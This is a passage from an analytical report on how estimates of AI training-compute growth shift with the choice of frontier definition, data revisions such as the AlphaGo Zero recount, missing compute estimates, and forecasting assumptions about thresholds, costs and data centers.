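A company's own models form an even smaller group. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 5.3x a year for OpenAI's top models since 2017 (2.5x to 10.2x), 4.9x for Google DeepMind's since 2012 (3.8x to 6.1x) and 7.1x for Meta's since 2015 (4.8x to 10.1x). The intervals overlap, so these estimates don't show that any of the three was scaling faster than the others.

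The choice of OpenAI models affects the growth estimate much more than the choice of company. When Epoch AI kept only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, the estimate rose from 5.3x to 10.9x a year, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. The flagship series began well below the frontier. GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in June 2018, about one five-hundredth of the compute used by the largest model on Epoch's list at the time. Many readers would still consider the flagships the natural series, since people use them to follow the company's progress.

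A single rate also hides how much the series slowed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2 used about 100 times the compute of GPT-1, GPT-3 about 160 times that of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. These multiples are fairly similar, but Lohn pointed out that the gaps between releases roughly doubled, from 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. The annual rate therefore fell from over 700x to about 50x and then to 4.5x. The single rate of 10.9x falls between the last two. Epoch itself called the flagship trend "incredibly noisy", said that a slowing curve would fit it better, and preferred the estimate based on all of OpenAI's top models.

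For Google DeepMind's models, the growth estimate depends on which trend is fitted. By BIC, a trend with a jump in 2018 fits far better than a straight line, with a lead of 34 points. But it was slightly worse at predicting models that Epoch AI had held back, so Epoch kept the straight line and reported growth of 4.9x. Choosing by BIC would have given 5.2x after the jump, and allowing only a bend would have given a slowdown to 3.5x. For the frontier as a whole, Epoch accepted a broken line, although it barely improved prediction.

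### Yearly medians

Some analysts compare one year's models with the next year's instead of fitting a line. *AI Sovereignty* did this with the yearly median training compute of notable models, but other statistics in the same paper imply very different histories of compute growth.

| Statistic | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 11,900x | 16x | 440x |
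| Median | 48x | 1.35x | 8.0x |
| Mean | 3.0x | 6.5x | 4.4x |
| Largest model | 0.76x | 13x | 3.2x |

The means look the most reasonable, but they depend heavily on a few models. Grok 4 alone accounts for a third of the compute behind the 2025 mean.

*AI Sovereignty* attributes the 48x to the arrival and rapid evolution of large language models, and uses only the 1.35x when it compares its growth rate with other estimates. It aims to project what future frontier models will require, using notable models because Epoch's frontier data cover few models and have many blank fields. Those are fair criticisms of the data, but the paper ends up projecting the needs of the largest models from the growth of a mid-range notable model.

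The mix of models changed considerably between 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's list of notable models, which differs slightly from the paper's version, has 64 models from 2023 and 54 from 2024. Median training compute on this list rose 44x. The share of models that Epoch doesn't label as language models, such as those for biology, robotics or images, fell from 36 percent to 17 percent. Most of these models are small, so including fewer of them raises the median even if no developer trains a larger model.

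The changing share of language models explains only a minority of the jump. Among language models alone, the median still rose 17x. If the split between language and other models had stayed the same as in 2023, the median would have risen 25x. On a logarithmic scale, the changing share accounts for about 25 percent of the jump by the first method and about 15 percent by the second.

The mix changed within language models too. On the list, 15 of the 41 language models from 2023 used less than 10^23 FLOP, compared with only 2 of the 45 from 2024. Leaving out these small models in both years reduces the rise in the median from 17x to about 8x, although applying the same minimum to both years lowers measured growth by construction. Small models may have become less important, or they may not yet have collected the citations that would make them notable. Which explanation is right can't be determined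 from the list. For the ten largest models of each year, the median rose 4.3x, close to the usual estimates of frontier growth.

Chance also affects these estimates. Because each year has only a few dozen models and their compute spans many orders of magnitude, the ratio between two yearly medians is uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction. That uncertainty is too small to explain a 44x rise if the underlying growth was an ordinary 4x or 5x. But the list's 1.3x rise for 2025 is based on only 22 models and has a rough 90 percent range of 0.4x to 3.6x, so the apparent halt could be a year of moderate growth.

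Even the small rise in 2025 came from the changing mix of language models and other models. The median language model used slightly less compute than in 2024 (4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, down from 4.3 × 10^24), while the share of other models fell again, to 1 in 22. The list stops in September 2025 and leaves out every model without a compute estimate.

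## Revised, missing and undisclosed compute estimates

A frontier rule uses each compute estimate twice. The estimate decides whether a model gets onto the list, and it also sets the height of the model's point on the graph, which pulls on the fitted line. For the second use, the effect of an error is easy to calculate:

change in slope = error × (release date − average release date) / S

The error is in orders of magnitude (OOM), and S is the sum of the squared gaps between each release date and the average release date. An error hardly changes the line's slope when the model's release date is near the average, but has more effect towards either end. The effect is harder to predict when the estimates are used to select frontier models, because one wrong value can also let other models in or keep them out.

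Google's FLAN 137B, which set a record in September 2021 in the worked example above, is probably such a case. Google made it by fine-tuning a 137-billion-parameter model from its LaMDA family. Epoch AI lists FLAN at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP but LaMDA, which has the same number of parameters, at 3.6 × 10^23. The higher value equals 6 × 137 billion parameters × 2.49 trillion tokens, which assumes that training covered the whole data set once. By the same formula, LaMDA's value implies only about 440 billion tokens.

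If FLAN used 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, correcting its estimate while keeping the same five records would lower the records' growth rate from 3.2x to 2.6x a year. But FLAN would no longer be a record, because Jurassic-1-Jumbo had used slightly more compute a month earlier. Megatron-Turing NLG and ERNIE 3.0 Titan would become records instead, which would raise the refitted rate to 2.8x. The top-five rate would fall less, from 3.6x to 3.4x, or to 3.2x if LaMDA, which would then be right at the threshold, were also counted.

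Rules that look for large values also tend to pick overestimates. If models' true compute has a spread of s around the average and the estimates have errors with a spread of e, then the part of a model's apparent lead over the average that is error is, on average,

e² / (s² + e²)

If s is one order of magnitude and errors are normally distributed, that share is about 8 percent for estimates Epoch AI labels "confident" and 45 percent for those it labels "speculative". A constant share would raise the measured frontier but have little effect on its slope. If developers disclose less each year, the share rises and the measured slope becomes too steep.

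### The AlphaGo programs

The estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have caused the most trouble. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) named them as the first models above 10^23 FLOP, with over ten times the compute of any earlier model. Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* implies about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. *Compute-intensive models*, a copy of Epoch's list from early 2025, lists 3.41 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3. GPT-3 therefore set a compute record in 2020 only if the lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero is used.

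The 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues is inconsistent about how much the two programs affected the trend. In their appendix on record-setting models, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that including the programs gave a "noticeably slower" trend for 2015 to 2022, with compute doubling once a year. Their table gives doubling times of 8.5 months with the programs and 7.5 months without, a much smaller difference than the text suggests. The table also contains an error, since the interval for the second figure ends at 7.1 months, below the median of 7.6. The programs clearly changed which later models counted as records, but the paper doesn't settle how much they changed the growth rate.

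In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, including the programs barely changed the growth rate of a straight line fitted to the running top ten, which was 5.26x a year with them and 5.30x without. They came out near the middle of the period, so they raised the line but hardly changed its slope. They had a much larger effect on a line with a bend around 2018, because they made it steeper before the bend and flatter after it. Growth after the bend was 3.3x a year with them and 4.2x without.

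Epoch wrote that the bent line, which gave growth of 3.3x, was the best fit when the two programs were included. But according to its table and a footnote, a line with a jump fit better, scoring six points better on BIC, and put recent growth at 4.4x. Leaving the programs out raised that figure only to 4.8x. The fall from 4.2x to 3.3x therefore depended on the shape of the line as well as on the two programs.

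Epoch has since cut both estimates sharply. Its table of notable models now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/500 of the early-2025 value, and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch's public changelog covers changes to the documentation and doesn't include a reason for the revisions.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Its larger version had 40 blocks of two convolution layers, each with 256 filters of 3 × 3 points on a 19 × 19 board. One layer takes 2 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 361 operations, so evaluating a single board position takes about 3.4 × 10^10. DeepMind used the network in two ways:

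- **Updating the network:** 3.1 million batches × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 = 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The factor of 3 covers the forward and backward passes.
- **Generating games:** 29 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 evaluations per move × 3.4 × 10^10 = 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The first total equals Epoch's new value, and the second is within a few percent of the old one. Epoch almost certainly stopped counting the games that AlphaGo Zero played to produce its own training data. DeepMind used the same amount of computation either way, so the revision reflects a different definition of training compute more than new information about the program.

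The revision greatly changes the growth measured over the following years. It makes GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, the record holder in October 2017. The table shows growth from that month's record to PaLM, which used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in April 2022.

| Record in October 2017 | Training compute | Growth to PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, early-2025 value | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.6x a year |
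| AlphaGo Zero, value implied by Lyzhov | 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.7x a year |
| GNMT, after the revision | 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.8x a year |

The last rate slightly overstates growth because GNMT's record was already a year old when the period began. Measured from GNMT's release, growth was 2.9x a year. Even so, excluding self-play removes most of the stagnation that Lyzhov saw among the largest models.

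The revision also changes which models qualify. If only AlphaGo Zero's old value is restored to the current table, there are three record dates between its release and PaLM's, compared with eight on the revised data. With that old value, a rule that requires a tenth of the previous record's compute would admit no models for two years, until AlphaStar in October 2019. Google's T5-11B would miss the threshold by about 3 percent. With the revised value, nine models from those two years qualify, including GPT-2.

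OpenAI estimated that training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch's current values put the rise at 1,400-fold. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) described the 300,000-fold rise as growth in the largest experiment. GNMT used 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which implies a doubling every 4.4 months over the same five years, compared with every 3.3 months for a 300,000-fold rise.

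Epoch had a good reason to treat the AlphaGo programs as outliers in 2024. At their revised compute values, they rank fifth and tenth at release, which puts them within the running top ten but not far enough above the other models to justify excluding them.

### What counts as training

The AlphaGo problem is likely to return, because developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer updates the model to favor the better ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains once on every token, counting generation adds a third to the compute for this stage. If only a tenth of the tokens are used for training, counting generation makes the total 4.3 times as large. Both increases are far below AlphaGo Zero's factor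 of 500, but the second could easily determine whether a model makes a top-five list.

The estimation method can determine which computation is counted, even if no one has chosen a definition. Lyzhov estimated AlphaStar's compute from 12 agents, each training for 44 days on 32 boards of Google's chips. An estimate based on hardware and training time includes everything the chips were doing, while counting operations from the network's design includes only the steps the analyst writes down.

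Epoch AI's total for a model includes the compute used to train any pretrained model it builds on, while fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. FinGPT-13B, a finance model, is near the bottom of the list in *Compute-intensive models*. Its developers fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama 2-13B in 17 hours on one gaming graphics card, for $17, but it is listed at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP because training Llama 2-13B took that much compute.

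Meta's Llama Guard has the same total, also taken from Llama 2-13B, although *Compute-intensive models* lists Llama 2-7B as its base. Llama 2-7B used 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so with the right base, Llama Guard would fall below the 10^23 floor.

The convention also affects the top of the list. At the end of 2022, the five largest notable models were Minerva, GPT-3.5, PaLM, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Google built Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM from PaLM, so one pretraining run filled four of the five places. A new model needed more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to enter the top five, but 8.6 × 10^23 would have been enough if each pretraining run had counted once. Cottier and colleagues avoided this problem by removing fine-tuned versions before ranking.

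Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, is harder to classify. Meta used Llama 4 Behemoth as a teacher for Llama 4 Maverick. Epoch lists Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP and Maverick at 2.2 × 10^24, so adding the teacher's compute would make Maverick's total about 25 times as large. Leaving the teacher out seems more sensible for a growth estimate, because its training run would otherwise be counted again for each student. But the resulting low figure for Maverick is not the compute it would have taken to train the model without a teacher.

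### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

By the end of 2024, Epoch could calculate training compute from the developer's published parameter and token counts for only one of the ten largest notable models. The table lists Epoch's current values with the methods described in its notes.

| Model | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 | Benchmark scores and hardware details |
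| GPT-4o | 3.8 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | Meta's parameter and token counts |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 | Benchmark scores |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 | xAI's statements comparing its models |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 | Benchmark scores |
| Doubao-pro | 2.5 | Unofficial parameter and token counts |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | Secondhand reports of hardware and training time |
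| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 | Benchmark scores, cluster details and an earlier model |

Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute that it had left out of the fit, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest listed error was for DeepSeek-V2, estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true value was 1.0 × 10^24.

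DeepSeek-V2's error probably arose because the method treats a higher score as evidence of more compute, even when the model scored higher by using its compute more efficiently. Since training methods improve over time, estimates for later models will tend to be too high unless the comparison models are equally efficient. For this reason, Epoch limited its comparison group to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. It also chose not to estimate compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out after the models it had estimated this way.

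Errors in the same direction within part of the period can distort estimated growth more than independent errors of the same size. For 42 models spread evenly over 5.5 years, roughly like Epoch's frontier language models, independent errors of about 2.2x would make the growth factor uncertain by only about 8 percent. If every estimate in the last fifth of the period were 2.2 times too high, true growth of 5x would look like 5.7x. Sevilla and colleagues' bootstrap multiplies each estimate by its own random number, so it accounts for independent errors but not shared ones.

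Epoch's estimates for the same model can differ widely between its own pages. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP on one page and 2.1 × 10^26 on another, and Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels Doubao-pro "high-precision" in one list and "speculative" in another. The labels can also overstate the uncertainty. GPT-4 is labeled "speculative", which allows an error of about 30x, but the calculation behind its entry gives a 90 percent interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, little more than a factor of two either way.

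### Models with no estimate

In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might be above it but lacked confirmed details. They noted that labs may also train large models without announcing them, and didn't know how many such models existed. Epoch AI's later list of models above 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries, 8 of them without a compute estimate. The models without estimates include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most important of their time. These are reasoning models, which do extra computation before answering. That raises their benchmark scores, so Epoch AI judged that it couldn't use those scores to estimate their training compute.

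When a model's compute is unknown, it is also uncertain which other models rank in the top N. If *u* models have no estimate, the true threshold for the top N lies between the Nth-largest and the (N − *u*)th-largest known values. It equals the Nth-largest if all the missing models are small, and the (N − *u*)th-largest if they are all very large.

At the end of April 2025, at least five language models on Epoch's 10^25 list had no compute estimate: o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The known values put the top-ten threshold at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and these five models could have raised it to 3.8 × 10^25 at most. The known top-five threshold was 3.8 × 10^25, but the five missing models could have filled the entire top five, so the known values put no upper limit on that threshold. Nobody thinks all five were larger than Grok 3, but the missing estimates are still a practical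 reason to prefer the top ten to the top five. Epoch's definition of a frontier model has moved in the opposite direction.

The fitted line will be too flat if the largest recent models have no compute estimates, and too steep if the missing models are smaller ones that would still have qualified. A line that is too flat seems more likely now, because the leading companies publish little about their largest models, while developers of downloadable models often publish parameter and token counts.

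The compute record may already be out of date. If it had grown 5x a year from Grok 4's level, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but Epoch AI has no public estimate above Grok 4's for any 2026 model. Companies may not have released a larger model, or they may have released one without enough information for an estimate. A frontier rule applied to the public list gives the same result in both cases.

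### The largest models and the most capable ones

Secrecy matters less if the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute, because an analyst can then roughly estimate an undisclosed model's compute from its capabilities. Epoch relied partly on this reasoning when it placed GPT-4.1 above 10^25 FLOP. The inference was fairly safe because 10^25 FLOP is a low threshold for a leading 2025 model.

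Assuming that a company's better model took more compute to train can put its models in the wrong order. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship release of August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. A company can improve a model while using less compute by starting from a smaller base model, training it more efficiently and doing more reinforcement learning.

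Whether GPT-5 counts as a frontier model depends on the definition. It can't be a record-setting model, because it used less compute than GPT-4.5, which Grok 3 and Grok 4 had already surpassed. To enter the top five, it needed more than 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, as in Epoch's table, GPT-5 could have used much less and still qualified. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, as on Epoch's other page, GPT-5 qualifies only if it used between 5.0 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A capability-based rule would include GPT-5 without a compute estimate, but its data point would still be missing from the graph.

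If companies get more capability from smaller training runs for a while, the compute used in the largest runs will grow more slowly even though models keep improving. The compute used to train the most capable models would slow more, or even fall for a time. Both trends would be correct, but a reader who saw only one could easily misjudge the other.

### Measuring companies instead of models

Analysts can work around the gaps by estimating how much compute each company has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI each rent or use, expressed as an equivalent number of NVIDIA H100 chips, with 90 percent intervals. This approach doesn't require a public list of models, and a company stays in the series even if it keeps a model's details secret. The analyst still has to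 choose which companies count as frontier developers.

Epoch AI also used company accounts to compare reported compute spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai with the estimated cost of final training runs for models released about a quarter later, allowing for the time between paying for compute and releasing a model. The comparison gives some idea of how much development work the usual training-compute totals leave out, although the final-run costs still depend on estimates for individual models.

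Neither measure can replace a training-compute trend, because companies also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. But the measures can show whether a trend is plausible. If a company's total compute triples in a year while its largest training run grows fivefold, that run's share of the year's compute must grow about 1.7 times. The share can keep growing at that rate for a few years if it starts small, but it can't exceed 100 percent.

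## What the choice does to forecasts

A small gap between annual growth factors becomes a large one within a few years. Epoch's old and new definitions of a frontier model gave 3.7x and 5.3x a year on the same data. Over five years, 3.7x a year multiplies compute about 690-fold and 5.3x about 4,200-fold, a sixfold difference. In general,

gap after T years = (faster growth factor / slower growth factor)^T

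After ten years, projections at these two rates differ 36-fold. The uncertainty in the growth rate under a single rule can matter as much. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x a year for its current headline estimate, which implies growth of between 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold over five years.

### From a growth factor to a date

Many forecasts ask when compute will cross some threshold. The wait is

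years to threshold = log(threshold / starting compute) / log(growth factor)

The growth factor affects forecast dates much less than forecast amounts of compute. The wait for any threshold is 27 percent longer at 3.7x than at 5.3x, because log 5.3 is 1.27 times log 3.7. The difference is a few weeks for a threshold just above today's record and more than a year for a distant one. The table starts from Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025.

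| Threshold | Date at 3.7x a year | Date at 5.3x a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | January 2026 | December 2025 | 1 month |
| 10^28 FLOP | October 2027 | April 2027 | 6 months |
| 10^29 FLOP | July 2029 | September 2028 | 10 months |
| 10^30 FLOP | April 2031 | January 2030 | 15 months |

At either rate, the record should have passed 10^27 FLOP by January 2026, yet Epoch has no public estimate above Grok 4's. If Grok 4 was still the largest training run in November 2026, every date in the table moves 16 months later, which is a bigger change than the choice of growth rate makes to any of them.

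The calculation also takes a slope fitted to a list of large models and applies it to the single largest one. This works only if the largest model at any given time has roughly the same lead over the rest of the list.

### Looking back from GPT-3

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI checked its recommended growth range of 4x to 5x a year by extrapolating from GPT-3, which was released in May 2020 and used 3 × 10^23 FLOP. For March 2023, the range gave 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10^25. For December 2023, it gave 4 to 8 × 10^25, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^25.

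Epoch then asked what someone with data only up to June 2020 would have predicted. In that data, training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. The table projects these rates, and the rates from the full data set, three and a half years forward from GPT-3.

| Growth factor | Where it comes from | Prediction for December 2023 | Error against Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
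|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | Notable models, to June 2020 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 times too low |
| 3.7x | Old frontier definition, to May 2024 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 times too low |
| 4x | Low end of Epoch's range | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 times too low |
| 5x | High end of Epoch's range | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 times too high |
| 5.3x | New frontier definition, to May 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 times too high |
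| 6.9x | Frontier models, to June 2020 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.2 times too high |

In 2020, the growth rate for notable models would have predicted the largest model's training compute better than the rate for frontier models, even though the frontier rate was the natural choice. The frontier rate still reflected the very fast growth before 2018. The geometric mean of the two rates, 4.7x a year, would have given a prediction within a factor of 1.4, but forecasters in 2020 had no particular reason to expect the errors to cancel.

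Epoch acknowledged that the projection from the early data was much less certain, but said it was still reasonably consistent with the later models. That is fair, but the projection covers a 15-fold range, so many other outcomes would also have been consistent with it.

The success of the 4x to 5x range is weak evidence for it, because Epoch chose the range using data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The test also can't distinguish between the definitions. Any rate from about 3.5x to 5.3x would have come within roughly a factor of two of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute, which is itself uncertain. The old definition's 3.7x gives an estimate that is too low, and the new definition's 5.3x gives one that is too high by a similar factor.

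The result also depends on the starting model. PaLM held the record in April 2022 with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Starting from PaLM, growth of 4x to 5x a year gives only 2.5 to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023. Reaching Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute from PaLM's required growth of 6x a year.

Grok 4 allows a fairer test, because xAI released it more than a year after Epoch published its range. Extrapolating from Gemini 1.0 Ultra at those rates gives 4.5 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. The forecast succeeded, though the choice of date helped. Just before xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the same extrapolation would have been five to seven times too high, since Gemini 1.0 Ultra still held the record. By November 2026 it was six to eleven times above the largest known run. Compute records rise in jumps, so a growth rate will usually look more accurate when checked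 on the day of a new record than on an ordinary day.

A better design fixes the cutoff and the test date in advance. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projects the number of notable models at each level of compute, comes close to this. Using data only up to 2022, its method predicted the number of new models above each of four high thresholds in 2024 with an average error of 5 models. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. These tests cover several thresholds but use the same test year.

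### Counting regulated models

Under a legal threshold, the growth rate of training compute affects how many models a regulator has to deal with. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, they forecast 45 to 148. When the threshold instead moves with the frontier, to include models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90 percent intervals run from about 6 to 35.

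Kumar and Manning start by assuming that the total compute available for AI grows about 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3x, the growth in the combined training compute of all notable models from 2017 to 2023, and 3.4x, from a compute forecast made for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. They give the lower figure three times as much weight, call the weighting subjective, and publish results for other weights. The table shows their median counts for the end of 2028.

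| Weight on 6.3x | Resulting growth | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7x a year | 150 | 64 | 15 |
| 25% (their main forecast) | 4.1x a year | 165 | 81 | 27 |
| 50% | 4.9x a year | 195 | 101 | 41 |

After four years, the highest growth rate in the table yields about three times as much compute as the lowest. Using the highest rate instead of the lowest raises the projected number of models above 10^25 FLOP by only 30 percent but nearly triples the number above 10^27.

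The forecasts assume that a share of total compute goes to training, and they divide that share into bands, each covering a factor of ten in training compute per model. If past patterns hold, each band gets about ten times as much compute as the band below it, and its models are ten times as large, so every band holds roughly the same number of models. Tripling total compute moves the frontier up by about half a band. This increases the number of models above a threshold by a large proportion if the threshold is just below the frontier, but by a small proportion if it is several bands below, where the count is already high. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run doesn't change, because that range always covers one band.

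The number of models in each band depends on how large a share of training compute goes to the biggest run. In one of Kumar and Manning's examples, a 5 percent share allows about 56 average-sized models in each band, and a 50 percent share allows about 5. The count also depends on how compute is split between large and small models. When they assumed that smaller models get considerably more of the compute than in the notable-models data, the median count above 10^25 FLOP rose from 165 to 359. For an old threshold, that assumption affects the count far more than whether compute grows 3.7x or 4.9x a year.

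Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with its own projection. Its median scenario assumed that compute would grow 4.6x a year and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The conservative and aggressive scenarios gave 61 and 528 for 2030. The results were consistently most sensitive to the total number of models and the distribution of compute among them. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run also strongly affected the results in the first years, but it had little effect on the count above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, because the frontier would be far past that level.

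The two forecasts differ slightly in what they include. Epoch counts each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from it, count as one model. Epoch also includes only models that would qualify as notable. It warned that for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the true total could be four or more times its projection.

Actual counts offer only a limited check so far. Kumar and Manning's method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, while Epoch's list had 24. Kumar and Manning forecast 32 to 64 by the end of 2025. Epoch's list had about 30 by April 2025, and a later version had 33. For models above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's median projection was 10 by the start of 2026. Grok 3 and Grok 4 clearly qualify, and GPT-4.5 does on one of Epoch's two estimates. Models with undisclosed compute could account for much of that shortfall,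 so it is weak evidence that the assumed growth rate was too high.

### Training costs

Estimates of how fast training costs are rising differ about as much as estimates of compute growth. Cottier and colleagues, using data to the end of 2023, found that costs grew 2.4x a year for models in the running top ten. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave a figure of 3.5x a year on its trends page, without stating which models or which measure of cost it used.

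The number of models in the frontier group probably explains little of the gap, since varying it barely changed Cottier and colleagues' estimate. The treatment of Google's chips could explain more. Excluding models trained on those chips raised the estimate to about 3x, which closes about 60 percent of the gap to 3.5x on a logarithmic scale. Switching to cloud rental prices closes only about a tenth of it.

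The later figure of 3.5x a year fits well with Epoch's other current estimates. Performance per dollar of chip spending has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Dividing Epoch's estimate of 5x annual growth in training compute by that rate gives cost growth of about 3.4x a year. The 3.5x figure may therefore differ from the earlier one more because it covers a later period and a narrower group of models than because Epoch estimated the same costs differently, but this can't be settled unless Epoch publishes its method.

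The difference in growth rates changes the forecast date of a widely quoted milestone, the first $1 billion training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, counting energy and the value that the hardware lost during the run. If the cost of the most expensive run grows 2.4x a year from March 2023, it reaches $1 billion in November 2026, which they rounded to the start of 2027. At 3.5x a year, it reaches $1 billion in October 2025.

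Changing the measure of cost has nearly as large an effect. Cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average. A cost that starts at $80 million and grows 2.5x a year reaches $1 billion in December 2025. The price of buying the hardware outright is higher still, at an estimated $800 million for GPT-4's cluster. Anyone quoting a date for the first billion-dollar training run needs to specify the kind of cost as well as the growth rate.

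### The largest computing sites

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months (2.5x a year) between 2019 and March 2025, based on 57 systems that ranked among the ten most powerful when they began operating. Epoch AI later found that the record for the largest single data center had doubled every seven months (3.3x a year) since August 2024.

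Growth rates that Pilz and colleagues published for other groups of systems suggest that this difference comes from the number format used to measure performance, rather than from the usual difference between a top-ten rule and a record-setting rule. Their main estimate measures performance on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch's uses 8-bit numbers. Chips that support the shorter format can do more operations a second with it.

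| Systems and period | Number format | Growth factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading systems, 2019 to March 2025 | 16-bit | 2.54x a year | 2.35x to 2.74x |
| Leading systems, July 2021 to March 2025 | 8-bit | 2.60x a year | 2.31x to 2.93x |
| Leading company-owned systems, 2019 to March 2025 | 16-bit | 2.69x a year | 2.47x to 2.92x |
| Leading company-owned systems, July 2021 to March 2025 | 8-bit | 3.17x a year | 2.78x to 3.61x |
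| Largest single data center, August 2024 to May 2026 | 8-bit | 3.3x a year | 2.3x to 5.1x |

Neither restriction changes the estimate much alone, but together they raise it from 2.54x to 3.17x, about 85 percent of the way to Epoch's figure on a logarithmic scale. Part of the increase arises because the 8-bit series starts later. Government laboratories owned many of the leading systems in 2019, and their machines grew more slowly, whereas companies own all of Epoch's record-holding sites. The remaining gap is too small to attribute to a specific cause, especially as Epoch's trend is based on ten points. Epoch calculated its range of 2.3x to 5.1x by randomly varying the capacities and dates in 1,000 simulations, and described it as illustrative rather than a true confidence interval.

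Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their main trend to about 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026. Epoch's record had reached 760,000 by late May. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different number formats, but the trend for all leading systems seems to have been too slow for the largest company sites.

Epoch's faster trend has held up since. Its fitted line, extended to November 2026, gives about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch now puts the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at 1.5 million. Epoch expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, then a return to trend around the end of that year, when two larger sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta Hyperion, are due to be completed. A regression on the records would miss this pause while it was happening, because no new points would enter the list. Epoch can forecast the pause without relying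 on the slope because it tracks construction through satellite images and permits.

### Growth rates and physical limits in published forecasts

The choice of definition also affects whether hardware appears to be keeping up with training runs. Pilz and colleagues compared the growth of their systems with Epoch's estimate that frontier training compute had grown 4.2x a year since 2018. Training runs had been lengthening by about 1.4x a year, so systems needed to grow about 3x a year to keep pace. Company-owned systems did grow 3.0x a year, measured in whichever number format gave the highest performance, and Pilz and colleagues say in a footnote that the match holds at least for this case. The paper's headline rate of 2.5x a year would have supported only about 3.6x annual growth in training compute.

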